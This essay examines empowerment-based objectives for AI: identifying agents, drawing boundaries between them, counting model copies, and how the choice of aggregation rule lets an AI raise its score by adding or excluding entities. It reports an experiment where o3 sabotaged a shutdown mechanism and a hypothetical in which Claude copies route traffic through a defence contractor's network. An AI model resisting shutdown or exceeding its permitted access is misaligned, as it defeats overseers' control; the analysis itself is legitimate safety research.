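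Fixing the frame prevents anyone from changing it to suit the case at hand, though it doesn't make the frame the correct one. Similarly, a voting age other than eighteen would have been defensible, but fixing the age prevents candidates from choosing whichever one favours them. The answer still depends on the definition's purpose. A definition designed to help engineers decide which programs need new tools may not be suitable for deciding whose options an AI should widen.

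### Two reports on the booking script

When an AI is built to empower others, whoever chooses the frame helps determine which systems count as agents. Suppose the script's author has moved to another town but still updates the code occasionally. The landlord hires two engineers to find the agents in the building. Both use the causal procedure and describe the script with the same two variables, the slot it requests and whether a washing machine gets booked. Each changes the booking system so that a request for one slot books another, and notifies everyone concerned, including the author.

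The first engineer watches the script for ten Sundays. It requests slot seven every time, so she concludes that its behaviour has settled. She therefore draws no arrow from the booking rule to the script's policy, and reports that the script is not an agent.

The second engineer waits a year. In the fifth month the author reads the notice and edits the code, and the script begins to request a different number. In a further trial, the engineer disconnects requests from bookings, and the author no longer edits the code when the booking rule changes. The arrow is therefore terminal. The engineer labels the request a decision and the booking a utility, and reports that the script is an agent. If she had added the code as a third variable, she would have labelled the code the decision instead, as happened with the blueprint, and reported that the author was the agent.

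The observations in both reports are true. The engineers disagree because one treated the code as a fixed part of the script and the other allowed time for it to change.

This month the building AI must choose between two improvements. It can unlock more of the shared rooms, which adds 1 bit to the tenant's empowerment, or let automated requests choose among sixty-four laundry slots instead of sixteen, which raises the script's empowerment from 4 bits to 6 and does nothing for the tenant. The AI will unlock the rooms if it relies on the first report and add the laundry slots if it relies on the second, even though its objective, its formula and the building are the same in both cases. If the AI wrote the report itself, it would be setting part of its own objective.

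## Where does one agent end and another begin?

An agent's boundary depends partly on why someone wants to draw it, but measurements can show when two supposed agents are jointly making a single choice. A test for agency doesn't determine how many agents to count. The building AI might accept that the tenants' association and each of its members act for reasons, and still not know whether to include one agent (the association), three (the members) or four (both) in its sum. The same problem arises for the tenant and her assistant, and for an assistant that copies itself.

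### Votes on connected questions

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from votes on connected questions. Suppose an association has three members, who have agreed to repair its roof if and only if the roof is failing and its fund can pay.

| | Is the roof failing? | Can the fund pay? | Repair it? |
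|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, so the association has to overrule one of its majorities to act sensibly. It could vote only on the first two questions and derive the third answer from them. It would then repair the roof even though two of its three members oppose the repair. List and Pettit conclude that a group can't stay consistent just by adopting its members' majority view on every question. It has to form its own attitudes, and they think we often need those attitudes to explain what the group does.

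One objection is that members can foresee the outcome of the voting rule and vote to change it. The second member opposes the repair because she thinks the fund can't pay for it. If she votes that the roof is sound, which she doesn't believe, the majority on that question changes and the repair fails. The minutes then record that the association considers the roof sound, though only one member does. An observer could have predicted this vote from what the members wanted, but would misunderstand it by treating the minutes as the beliefs of a single agent.

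It is also possible that the rule alone explains the group's answer. A spreadsheet could combine the first two majorities and return the same answer, and nobody would call it an agent. This objection is weaker against groups that have no fixed rule. When members of such a group notice an inconsistency, they discuss which earlier decision to give up, and List and Pettit think a group that corrects itself in this way has a better claim to be an agent.

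The law already treats many organisations as units. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an ordinary corporation remains one legal actor even after every part of it has changed, and that a court can hold it responsible when nobody knows which employee did wrong. That is a good reason to count a company once when assigning liability, but it doesn't show whether the company's options are additional to those of the people in it.

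### What one vote is worth

Suppose the three members settle a single question, yes or no, by majority. The association can bring about either result, so it has 1 bit. If the other two members vote at random, the result matches a member's own vote unless both of them go the other way, which happens one time in four. Her vote is therefore like the faulty light switch, with a failure rate of 25 per cent:

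1 − H(0.25) ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

The three members' bits add up to about 0.57, which is less than the association's one bit. An AI that counts only the members misses nearly half of what they can do by acting together. If it also counts the association, it counts about 1.57 bits for one decision with two possible results.

Each member's empowerment also depends on what the AI assumes about the other two. If they always vote the same way, her vote never matters and she has no empowerment. If they always vote opposite ways, her vote decides the result and she has 1 bit. A member who votes last, after hearing two random votes, faces each situation half the time, so she has 0.5 bits on average, while the association has 1 bit in all three cases.

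In the alternative in Heitzig and Potham's footnote, every group of people has a collective power, which would count what the members can do together. The aggregate would include all of these groups, so nobody would have to decide whether the association is an agent.

The groups are difficult to combine because they overlap. Any two members who vote together decide the result, so each of the three pairs has 1 bit, and so does the full group. If the AI added these to the single members' figures, one yes-or-no vote would be worth 4.57 bits. The footnote doesn't give a formula for combining the groups. A building with 40 residents also has about 1.1 trillion possible groups, nearly all of which have never acted together.

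### A tenant and her assistant

Suppose the tenant picks one of four rooms and her assistant books the room she names. Her commands and the assistant's messages to the booking system each have a capacity of 2 bits, because each of the four choices leads to a different booking. An AI that added the two capacities would get 4 bits, although only four bookings are possible. The total would be correct if she booked her own room and the assistant independently chose one of four heating settings.

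The AI can tell these cases apart by calculating joint capacity, which is how much the command and the message can determine together when treated as a single actuator. With the obedient assistant, the joint capacity is 2 bits, because the booking depends only on the message. Subtracting this from the sum of the separate capacities gives 2 bits, the amount the AI would have counted twice. With the independent assistant, the difference is zero. For the three voters, it is negative, because they can determine more together than the sum of what each can determine alone.

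However, joint capacity doesn't show whose choice it was, because calculating it ignores how the assistant's message depends on the tenant's command. To find out how closely the assistant follows her commands, the AI should preserve that dependence and measure H(message | command), the uncertainty about the message that remains once the AI knows the command. This is zero if the assistant does exactly as she says.

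Now suppose two of the rooms are quiet and two are lively, and she says only which kind she wants. The assistant has to choose between two rooms, so up to 1 bit of uncertainty remains. It could make that choice by judgement or by chance. If it uses a random number generator, nothing else the AI knows will predict its choice. If it picks the room with fewer bookings next door, its choices will follow the calendar, and they should change if it learns that the calendar is wrong. Kenton and colleagues look for changes of this kind in their experiments.

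The AI can now give the tenant 1 bit for choosing the kind of room and the assistant 1 bit for choosing the room itself, which makes 2 bits with nothing counted twice. That total is right, but the measurement doesn't determine how to divide it. This split credits the tenant first and gives the assistant only what it adds. If the AI started with the assistant, the assistant would get both bits and the tenant none, because the message alone determines the booking.

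### Finding boundaries by prediction

Biologists have a similar problem with ant colonies, and with viruses, which can't reproduce without a host cell. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information about itself from its past into its future. They write that, ideally, visitors to another planet could use such a definition to find individuals while knowing very little about the life there. On their account, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others, as a body contains cells.

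An early version of the work, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), sets out a procedure. The observer divides the measured variables into a system S and its environment E, and asks how well the two together predict the system's next state:

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

The first term on the right is the system's autonomy, or how much its present state helps predict its next one. The second is its non-closure, or how much the environment adds to that prediction. As with the tenant and her assistant, the observer could credit the environment first, which would change the size of each term but not their sum.

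The observer then moves variables from the environment into the system. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the new variable probably belongs inside. Suppose the tenant names one of four rooms at random each week, and her assistant books it for the week after. The assistant's last booking doesn't help predict its next one, so by itself it has no autonomy and 2 bits of non-closure. Moving her commands into the system raises autonomy to 2 bits and lowers non-closure to zero, so the boundary goes around both. If the assistant ignored her and booked the four rooms in rotation, it would have 2 bits of autonomy without her. Including her commands would change neither measure, so she would stay outside.

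Those results are sensible, but this kind of autonomy isn't agency. The hour hand of a clock, which moves through twelve positions, has 3.6 bits of it. The script that always requests slot seven has none, because its next request is certain even without knowing the last one. Krakauer and colleagues also show that autonomy never falls when the system grows. Adding a second, unrelated clock doubles the figure, and only the condition on non-closure prevents the two clocks from counting as one individual, since the first had no non-closure to begin with. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, a study of simulated ecosystems, uses a stricter rule. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse.

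Sometimes neither side predicts anything by itself. The standard example is the exclusive-or function, which works like a stairwell lamp with a switch at each end. If the switches are equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both lets us work it out. There is no natural way to split that one bit of information between the people at the two ends.

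Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure needs suitable variables and a suitable time scale, which we can rarely know in advance. Hourly records of the association's bank balance would hardly ever show a change, and membership lists taken thirty years apart might have no names in common. The researchers hope that trying many variables and time scales will show which ones work.

Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, notes that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to separate a system from its environment, which is more than a million for twenty variables. In his account, a collection counts as an individual if treating it as one reduces the computation needed for prediction and also allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. He describes a model in which fungi and algae can combine into lichens. With limited computing power, tracking the lichens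 is an effective way to predict the population, though it loses some accuracy. By the same reasoning, a caretaker who can't follow the opinions of every member of an association should treat the association as one individual, but an AI with more data and computing power might not need to.

Another approach uses Markov blankets, an idea from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the values of those variables, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have proposed that an organism's sensors and actuators form a Markov blanket that marks the organism's boundary. For the stairwell thermostat, the blanket would be the sensor reading and the valve position.

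Critics object that Markov blankets are too common to mark out agents. When rain wets a path and the path freezes, the wetness of the path is a blanket between the rain and the ice, but neither the rain nor the ice is an agent. Critics also object that a blanket belongs to a statistical model. Adding or removing a variable can move the blanket, so showing that a particular blanket is a boundary in the world requires a further argument.

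### One learning system or two?

A boundary between agents can also run through a single program. Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example contains two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. In the detailed model, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate of the reward for the actor's action, and the critic's utility is higher when that estimate is closer to the actual reward.

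If actions begin to have different effects on the world, the critic revises its estimates. The actor changes its choices only because the estimates have changed, and would not change them if someone held the critic's rule fixed. The coarser model leaves out the estimates and has one agent, which acts to get reward.

Kenton and colleagues reject a third description, which counts the critic, but not the actor, as an agent. The critic's only goal is to make accurate estimates, so this description implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. But the system as a whole is trying to influence both, so drawing the boundary in the wrong place can hide what a system is doing.

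If an AI sums the empowerment of each agent, the total depends on whether it counts the actor and critic as one agent or two. With four actions that have four different results, the actor has 2 bits. The critic also has 2 bits, because it can steer the actor to any of the four by changing its estimates. The sum is therefore 4 bits for two agents and 2 for one. As with the obedient assistant, though, the joint capacity is 2 bits either way, so an AI that used joint capacity here wouldn't need to decide how many agents there are.

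### Copies of a language model

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. Claude, Anthropic's language model, offers to speed up someone's home internet connection and makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can find the one that approved the change. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the Claudes are one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

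Agents could be counted in several ways. One is by weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which would make every conversation with the same model part of one agent. Another is by conversation, so that opening a new window would create a new agent. Either way, an assistant can gradually receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original is left. If a copy also receives the whole conversation so far, it has as good a claim to be the original as the model it came from.

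Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals, because they want to know whom the law should penalise. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is equally happy no matter which of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both for what either does, and should treat them as one agent.

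Treating the twins Anna and Betty as one agent is reasonable when a court sets penalties, but it would be a mistake when the building's AI is trying to empower them. If Anna's door jams, she can't leave her flat, however devoted she is to Betty and however freely Betty can move about. An AI that counted the twins as one agent could overlook Anna's loss because Betty still had options.

It is also hard to tell what goals a set of copies has, because two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held the only copy and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a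 sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is thin, since the more dramatic wording could have increased resistance without any such concern.

Their own proposal is for the law to create "algorithmic corporations", so that nobody has to look for the goals directly. Each corporation would have a human owner, its own property and a digital certificate that AIs need in order to act in its name. An AI that controlled a corporation would have a reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste the corporation's money and computing power. Corporations whose certificates were shared with the wrong AIs would run out of both, so in time each surviving corporation should behave like one agent. Nobody has tested this prediction with real corporations of this kind. The building AI could count agents from the register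 of corporations, although an owner might register several where one would do.

Experiments can separate copies more directly. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) studies cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Comparing the content of two exact copies of a pattern can't tell them apart, but disturbing one need not affect the other. Doubrovinski counts two patterns as separate if, for at least three-quarters of the possible disturbances to the first, observing the second gives almost no information about the disturbance.

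We could try something similar with the eighteen Claudes. Suppose an experimenter puts one of sixteen notes, chosen at random, into the memory of one copy. If we can tell from the others' behaviour which note it was, 4 bits have passed between them, and they are probably sharing messages or memory. If we can't tell anything about the note, they are running separately, however similar they are. The test needs a threshold, because two neighbours who talk to each other would also pass on the note, and they are still two people. Doubrovinski grades a split by the range of thresholds over which it lasts, rather than relying on a single threshold. Under one simple rule, a square pattern q cells wide splits into four individuals within q steps, and the range grows roughly with q², so the split is clearer for larger patterns.

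How much the count matters depends on what the copies control and on how the AI combines their figures. If each of the eighteen Claudes controls its own device with four settings, they have 2 bits each, or 36 in total. Counted as one agent, they have 4¹⁸ possible combinations, which is also 36 bits. If they all control the same device, and each could change its setting while the others left it alone, counting them separately still gives 36 bits, but their joint capacity is only 2 bits.

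With Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, the count can matter even when every copy has its own device. They designed it for humans, but the building AI could apply it to anything in its counted set:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is the power of each counted individual, the sum runs over all of them, and ξ sets how much extra weight the formula gives the least powerful. Suppose ξ = 1 and the tenant can choose among four rooms, which also gives her 2 bits on the same measure. If the Claudes are one agent with 36 bits, they have almost no effect on the total, and doubling the tenant's choice of rooms raises P by 1 bit. If they are eighteen agents with 2 bits each, doubling her choice raises P by only 0.04 bits, while doubling the settings on all eighteen devices raises it by 0.93 bits. The AI would therefore open more rooms to the tenant if it counted one Claude, but upgrade the devices if it counted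 eighteen.

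## Should the AI count every agent, or only people?

Counting only people is easier to defend as a precaution than as a view about who matters. It stops large numbers of machines from outweighing people, and it includes people who would fail a test of agency. But it leaves out animals and any machine that turns out to have interests of its own. Even a perfect test of agency wouldn't settle whom to count, because it would identify agents without showing whether an AI should widen their options.

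### All agency outside the AI

Cannell prefers to count agents as broadly as possible. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he asks whether an AI built to empower others would serve all of humanity, and perhaps animals, aliens, the dead, fictional beings or the earth as well. He answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agency. He notes that some people's altruism already extends this far, and that people have acted for the sake of the dead and imaginary beings.

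He also thinks that a broad idea of agency will probably hold up better over time. He warns that an AI that served only a short list of people might try to end human reproduction, since raising children uses a lot of resources. He expects people to move their minds onto computers eventually, and a rule that required a human body would then exclude them.

Cannell considers agency fairly easy to recognise. Building on the definition that Kenton and colleagues use, he suggests that agents are systems that maintain their power over the future. This would exclude a thermostat, which does nothing if the valve it controls seizes up, but include a tenant who calls a locksmith when the door jams. However, it would also include a router that switches to a second line when the first one fails, and few people would want an AI to devote itself to empowering routers.

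A comment posted under *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a 2023 reply to Cannell, turns the idea into something an AI could calculate. It proposes empowering any agency in the outside world, "weighted roughly by observational evidence for that agency". The sum then becomes

U = the sum of wᵢEᵢ over everything with an actuator

where wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the evidence that i is an agent. Nobody has to draw a line between agents and other things. The comment compares this with human altruism and gives the example of children who feel for inanimate objects because they model them as agents. That example also counts against the proposal, since the children are mistaken about the objects.

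The same comment questions whether a single human brain is the right unit. People are partly altruistic, so an AI that expanded only what a person could do herself would miss some of what she cares about. The comment suggests modelling each person's interests as including other people's, much as a search engine ranks a page partly by the rank of the pages that link to it.

Suppose we apply this to empowerment. Two neighbours have 2 and 3 bits, and each cares half as much about the other as about themselves. The first then has a value of 2 plus half the second's value, and the second has 3 plus half the first's. These values come to 4.67 and 5.33, or 10 in total, so each of the neighbours' bits counts twice, while each bit held by a tenant nobody cares about would count once. An AI that used this rule would favour people with friends, which is probably the opposite of what most of us would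 want.

The 2023 reply goes further than Cannell. It warns that an AI might paralyse people to preserve their options, or forbid someone from living alone in the mountains because that would make him less powerful. It therefore prioritises the diversity of states in the whole universe, past and future, over the empowerment of others. The AI then does not have to identify agents, but the options it preserves no longer have to belong to anyone.

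A reader of Cannell's essay raised a more practical difficulty by asking how anyone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and said they had no idea. The formula would give a number for the turtle if somebody specified its actions and what they affect, but it is much less clear whether a turtle with a higher number would be better off.

### A million thermostats

Weights also run into trouble with large numbers. Give the tenant a weight of 1 and a thermostat a weight of 0.001, which seems cautious. A million thermostats with 1 bit each then add

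1,000,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 1,000 bits

to the sum, while the tenant adds 2. If the AI could double the number of positions on every valve, it would gain another 1,000 weighted bits, so it would choose that over anything it could do for her.

A city with a million thermostats would also have many tenants. If it had a million tenants with 2 bits each, their 2 million bits would far exceed the thermostats' 1,000. The weighting stops working when machines outnumber people by roughly the inverse of the weight. That is unlikely with thermostats but easy with software, since one person could start a million copies of the booking script in an afternoon. A smaller weight only raises the number of copies needed to outweigh people.

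The weight of 0.001 is also lower than the evidence supports. By Orseau and colleagues' test, a thermostat is about equally likely to be an agent or a device. If the weight is the probability of being an agent, each thermostat gets about 0.5, and a million of them add 500,000 bits. But if the AI's model of agents allowed only one goal at a time, a tenant who changes her mind halfway down the stairs could get a weight of about one in a trillion.

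Treating the weight as a probability also hides a gamble. The thermostats are all alike, so presumably either all of them are agents or none are. With a weight of 0.001, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI is helping a million agents, and otherwise it is helping none. The weighted sum is the same as for helping a thousand agents for certain. Some people would accept this gamble, but they should do so knowingly.

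The aggregate that favours the least powerful doesn't solve the problem. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k others who start with 1 bit of choice each can make up for taking one person's only bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1, where ξ again sets the extra weight given to the least powerful. Protecting one tenant against a million thermostats would require a ξ of about 20.

One of the axioms is anonymity, so the aggregate depends on how much power there is at each level and not on who holds it. This is a good axiom for a population of humans. But if thermostats entered the formula on the same terms, the AI could not disconnect a single thermostat and remove its one bit of power, no matter how much a million people stood to gain.

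A threshold deals with the thermostats more simply. For example, the AI could count a system fully if the probability that it is an agent is at least 0.9, and otherwise ignore it. This excludes the thermostats however many there are, but it makes small errors matter a great deal. If each of a building's 40 residents has a true score of 0.95, and the AI's estimates have a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16 per cent of the estimates will fall below 0.9. The AI would then leave out about six residents at a typical assessment. With weights, an error of that size would have reduced the bits counted for each of them by only about 5 per cent.

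A compromise would be to give no weight to agency below 0.5, full weight above 0.9, and steadily increasing weight in between. An error of 0.05 could then change a resident's weight by at most 0.125. But the thermostats, at about 0.5, are where the weight starts to increase, so if the AI overestimated their agency by even 0.01, a million of them would add 25,000 bits.

### People who fail agency tests

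Any threshold on agency will exclude some people. A sleeping person is the easiest case to fix. If her door handle started working differently at two in the morning, she wouldn't adapt, so a tester who recorded only that night would classify her as a device. Recording a whole week would correct the error.

Infants can show the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for if the tester picks the right action. In experiments that the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier began in the 1960s, infants two or three months old lay under a mobile with a ribbon tied from it to one ankle. They kicked more while kicking moved the mobile, and returned to their usual rate once it no longer did. A building AI that tested residents with door handles and printed notices would miss this adaptation in infants.

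Severe dementia is a harder case. A woman who can't remember the notice can't respond to it, and her choices may be too irregular to predict well from any goal. Observing her for longer wouldn't help, because her condition is likely to get worse. An AI that applied the test strictly would stop counting her as an agent while she was becoming more dependent on the building.

Heitzig and Potham's approach includes her because it uses a list of people and requires nobody to pass a test, which is a strong argument for it. But including her isn't enough if the AI measures the wrong thing. Channel capacity never falls when the AI adds options, so an AI that used it as its measure would offer her as many as possible, including ones she'd find bewildering.

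Heitzig and Potham's own measure allows for mistakes. In one of their models, a person chooses among k options and is b times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other. The chance that she gets what she wants is b/(b + k − 1), so extra options make a mistake more likely. With the setting they favour, her power is

I = log₂(k × (b/(b + k − 1))²)

which is highest when k = b − 1. Suppose b is 9 for the tenant and 3 for a neighbour with dementia, and the AI can offer each of them two rooms or eight.

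| | Two rooms | Eight rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant (b = 9) | 0.70 bits | 1.34 bits |
| Neighbour with dementia (b = 3) | 0.17 bits | −0.47 bits |

The AI would therefore open eight rooms to the tenant and two to her neighbour. If ξ is 1, a small further gain to the neighbour would then count 2.25 times as much as the same gain to the tenant, because the aggregate gives more weight to whoever has less power. This seems humane, but it depends on a good estimate of b. An AI that underestimated b would take choices away from someone who could have managed them.

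Heitzig and Potham also expect their AI to provide the means of self-harm only if it believes that the person most probably won't use them for that. By the same reasoning, it would put a gate across the stairs for an infant, who loses some options now but keeps many more for later. This reasoning could also justify keeping a competent adult out of the roof garden, so much depends on how well the AI predicts what people will do.

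### Reasons to leave machines out

A humans-only rule also suits Heitzig and Potham's objective, which they designed mainly out of worry that AI will disempower people. They acknowledge that their own AI might gain more power than the humans it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it could understand. They think it debatable whether this would be a problem if people became more powerful too. But if the objective also counted AI systems, the AI would be rewarded for increasing machine power, which is now a side effect.

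Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, an earlier version of the work, also lists greater inequality between individual humans and AI systems among the possible effects. The case for leaving machines out rests on what might go wrong if an AI counted them by mistake, and it would still hold if some machines did have interests. Neither paper argues that machines could never deserve to be counted.

Excluding an organisation such as a tenants' association needs a separate argument, because its members are all human. One of Heitzig and Potham's first principles, individualism, is that aggregate power depends only on the power of individual humans. The stronger reason to exclude the association is that it overlaps with its members, so counting both would count some of the same power twice.

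### Interests instead of agency

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument against stopping at humans. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argues that any being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the being's species. A mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being kicked along the road. This standard includes the infant, the sleeper and the woman with dementia, however well they pursue goals. It excludes the thermostat, even if it keeps the stairwell at exactly 18 degrees, unless there is reason to think thermostats can suffer.

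Singer also argues against excluding animals because they lack abilities such as reasoning or language. Some humans lack these abilities too, and a standard low enough to include every human will also include many animals. The humans-only rule therefore has to rest on species membership itself, or on practical grounds like those in the last subsection.

The three positions treat the building's five candidates quite differently:

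| Candidate | All agency, weighted by evidence | Humans only | Whatever has interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Counts, usually with a high weight | Counts | Counts |
| Her language-model assistant | Probably counts with a high weight | Doesn't count | Counts only if it has interests |
| Booking script | Weight depends on the goals the tester lists | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Thermostat | Counts with a weight of about 0.5 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
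| Tenants' association | Counts alongside its members | Counts through its members | Counts through its members |

The main difficulty with interests is finding out who has them. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in 2024, finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. If the AI weighted each animal by how likely it is to be conscious, it would face the same problem as with the thermostats. At a weight of 0.01 each, 10,000 ants in a nest under the courtyard would count as much as 100 people.

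Language models are even harder to judge. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that AI companies should start to prepare. It treats agency as a possible basis for moral status, separate from consciousness. If that is right, the tests in earlier sections might provide some evidence about interests after all. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence, because it learned from text in which people describe their own feelings.

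An animal can also have interests without benefiting from more options. A hen in the courtyard needs warmth, food and space, but an AI that maximised the number of states she could bring about might give her a panel of switches to peck. For animals, it would probably be better to limit what the AI may do to them than to add their bits to its score. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar limit for people, under which an AI could help its current user only in ways not expected to reduce aggregate human power. A rule against harming the hens could work the same way, without anyone having to compare a hen's bits with a tenant's.

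### Telling people from machines

If the AI counts only people, it has to know which of the parties writing to it are people, and it can no longer reliably tell from conversation.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 participants, some of them undergraduates and the rest found online. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then chose which was the human. Some models were instructed to act like a rather introverted young person who knew internet slang. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its rounds with these instructions. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, in 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance.

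Without the instructions, GPT-4.5 answered in its usual style and won only 36 per cent of the time, so the experiment shows what a model could do when someone wanted it to pass. The interrogators weren't just guessing, because ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won only 23 per cent. Each conversation also lasted only five minutes. A building AI with years of messages, lift journeys and radiator settings would have far more evidence, although the tenant's assistant could have written most of the messages.

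People can mistake an AI for a human or a human for an AI. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 500 participants, each interrogator talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent. An AI that relied on such judgements would have included GPT-4 more often than not and excluded about a third of the people.

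Having a machine do the judging doesn't help much either. In a 2024 study by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers judged transcripts of Turing tests conducted by others. Both the models and the human readers were less accurate than the original interrogators, and did worse than chance overall. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The building AI would often be in a similar position when reading its correspondence, judging messages without having asked the questions. The models in all these experiments are now old, and newer ones are probably no worse at imitation.

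### Personhood credentials

An alternative to judging people by what they write is to check once that someone is a person and give her a way to prove it later. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work without revealing who she is.

An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. Her phone then holds a secret number that the issuer has certified without learning it. When she opens an account, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that she holds a certified secret without revealing anything else about it. The phone can also compute a pseudonym by scrambling the secret together with the service's name. She gets the same pseudonym each time at one service, so she can't open a second account there. Two services can't link her pseudonyms, even if they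 compare records.

A credential thus proves that an issuer once accepted a person and that whoever is making the request has her secret, but not that she is making the request herself. The tenant could let her assistant use the credential, sell it, or have it stolen. Adler and colleagues suggest expiry dates and repeated checks, which would reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Each issuer also enforces the limit of one credential per person only for its own credentials. If the building accepted credentials from three issuers, its 40 residents could open 120 accounts.

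Credentials can also exclude some of the people that agency tests exclude. An infant can't use a credential, a person with severe dementia may be unable to renew one, and someone without identity papers may never get one. If the AI counted only credential holders, each of these people would need a guardian or an exemption.

The largest working system of this kind is World, built by a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A device photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, and the system checks that nobody has already enrolled with a matching code. The project reported more than 10 million verified people in 2025. Authorities in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered it to stop collecting iris data, at least temporarily. European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet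 could hold a personhood credential, but its main purpose is to let people prove facts such as their name or age.

### Identifiers for AI agents

We could identify AI systems instead of asking people to prove that they are people. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, including any past incidents.

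*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to link an assistant to its user. The tenant would sign a digital token that names her, her assistant and what it may do for her. When the assistant books the laundry, the building AI could check the token and record that the assistant made the request on her behalf. If 50 of the 52 bookings from her account last year came with such tokens, the AI would know that the assistant had made most of them, which it could not learn from the account's capacity. It would then have a reason to ask whether she was still choosing her own slots.

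Simpler identifiers were already in use in 2025. That year, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for its users, began signing its requests to websites. A site can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's system. The signature doesn't show whether the agent understood what its user wanted.

A missing signature is weak evidence of who or what sent a request. The booking script doesn't sign its requests because its author wrote it before anyone thought of signing them. The tenant's requests are also unsigned, as are those from an assistant that logs in with the tenant's password. Identifiers can mark machines whose makers cooperate and credentials can mark people who enrol, but an unmarked request could still come from either a person or a machine.

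An AI that serves a single building can avoid most of this. The landlord has a register of tenants, and the caretaker knows the 40 residents by sight, including the infant and the woman with dementia. Together they could list the residents in an afternoon, and a chatbot couldn't get on the list by writing convincing messages. When an AI deals with millions of strangers online, nobody knows them all by sight.

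## What does an AI gain if it decides who counts?

An AI that decides who counts can raise its score without widening anyone's options. The aggregation rule, which combines the empowerment of everything counted into one score, determines whether the AI gains by adding entities or by leaving people out. An AI that deals with millions of strangers has no caretaker to list who counts, so its designers may well let it decide.

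### Adding entities and leaving people out

If the AI's score is a simple sum of channel capacities, the AI can raise it by counting more entities. Channel capacity is never negative, so an extra entity can't lower the total, and it raises the total if it has any effect on the world. Forty tenants with 3 bits each give a sum of 120 bits. Counting the booking script, which can request any of sixteen slots, would add 4 bits, as much as doubling the options of four tenants. Counting thirty copies of the script would add 120 bits, as much as all the tenants together.

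The formula of Heitzig and Potham has the opposite effect:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person, with power I, adds a positive term to the sum. Because of the minus sign, each added person lowers the score P, and someone with little power lowers it most. Heitzig and Potham hold the set of humans fixed, so their AI can't raise its score by leaving people out. The calculations below show what would happen if the AI kept their formula but could choose the set.

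The table starts from two people with 3 bits each and sets ξ, the extra weight for the least powerful, to 1. It includes a plain average for comparison.

| Counted set | Sum | Average | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with 3 bits each | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| The two people and a thermostat with 1 bit | 7 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| The two people and a person with 0 bits | 6 | 2 | −0.32 |
| The two people and a person with 10 bits | 16 | 5.33 | 1.99 |
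| Only one of the two people | 3 | 3 | 3 |

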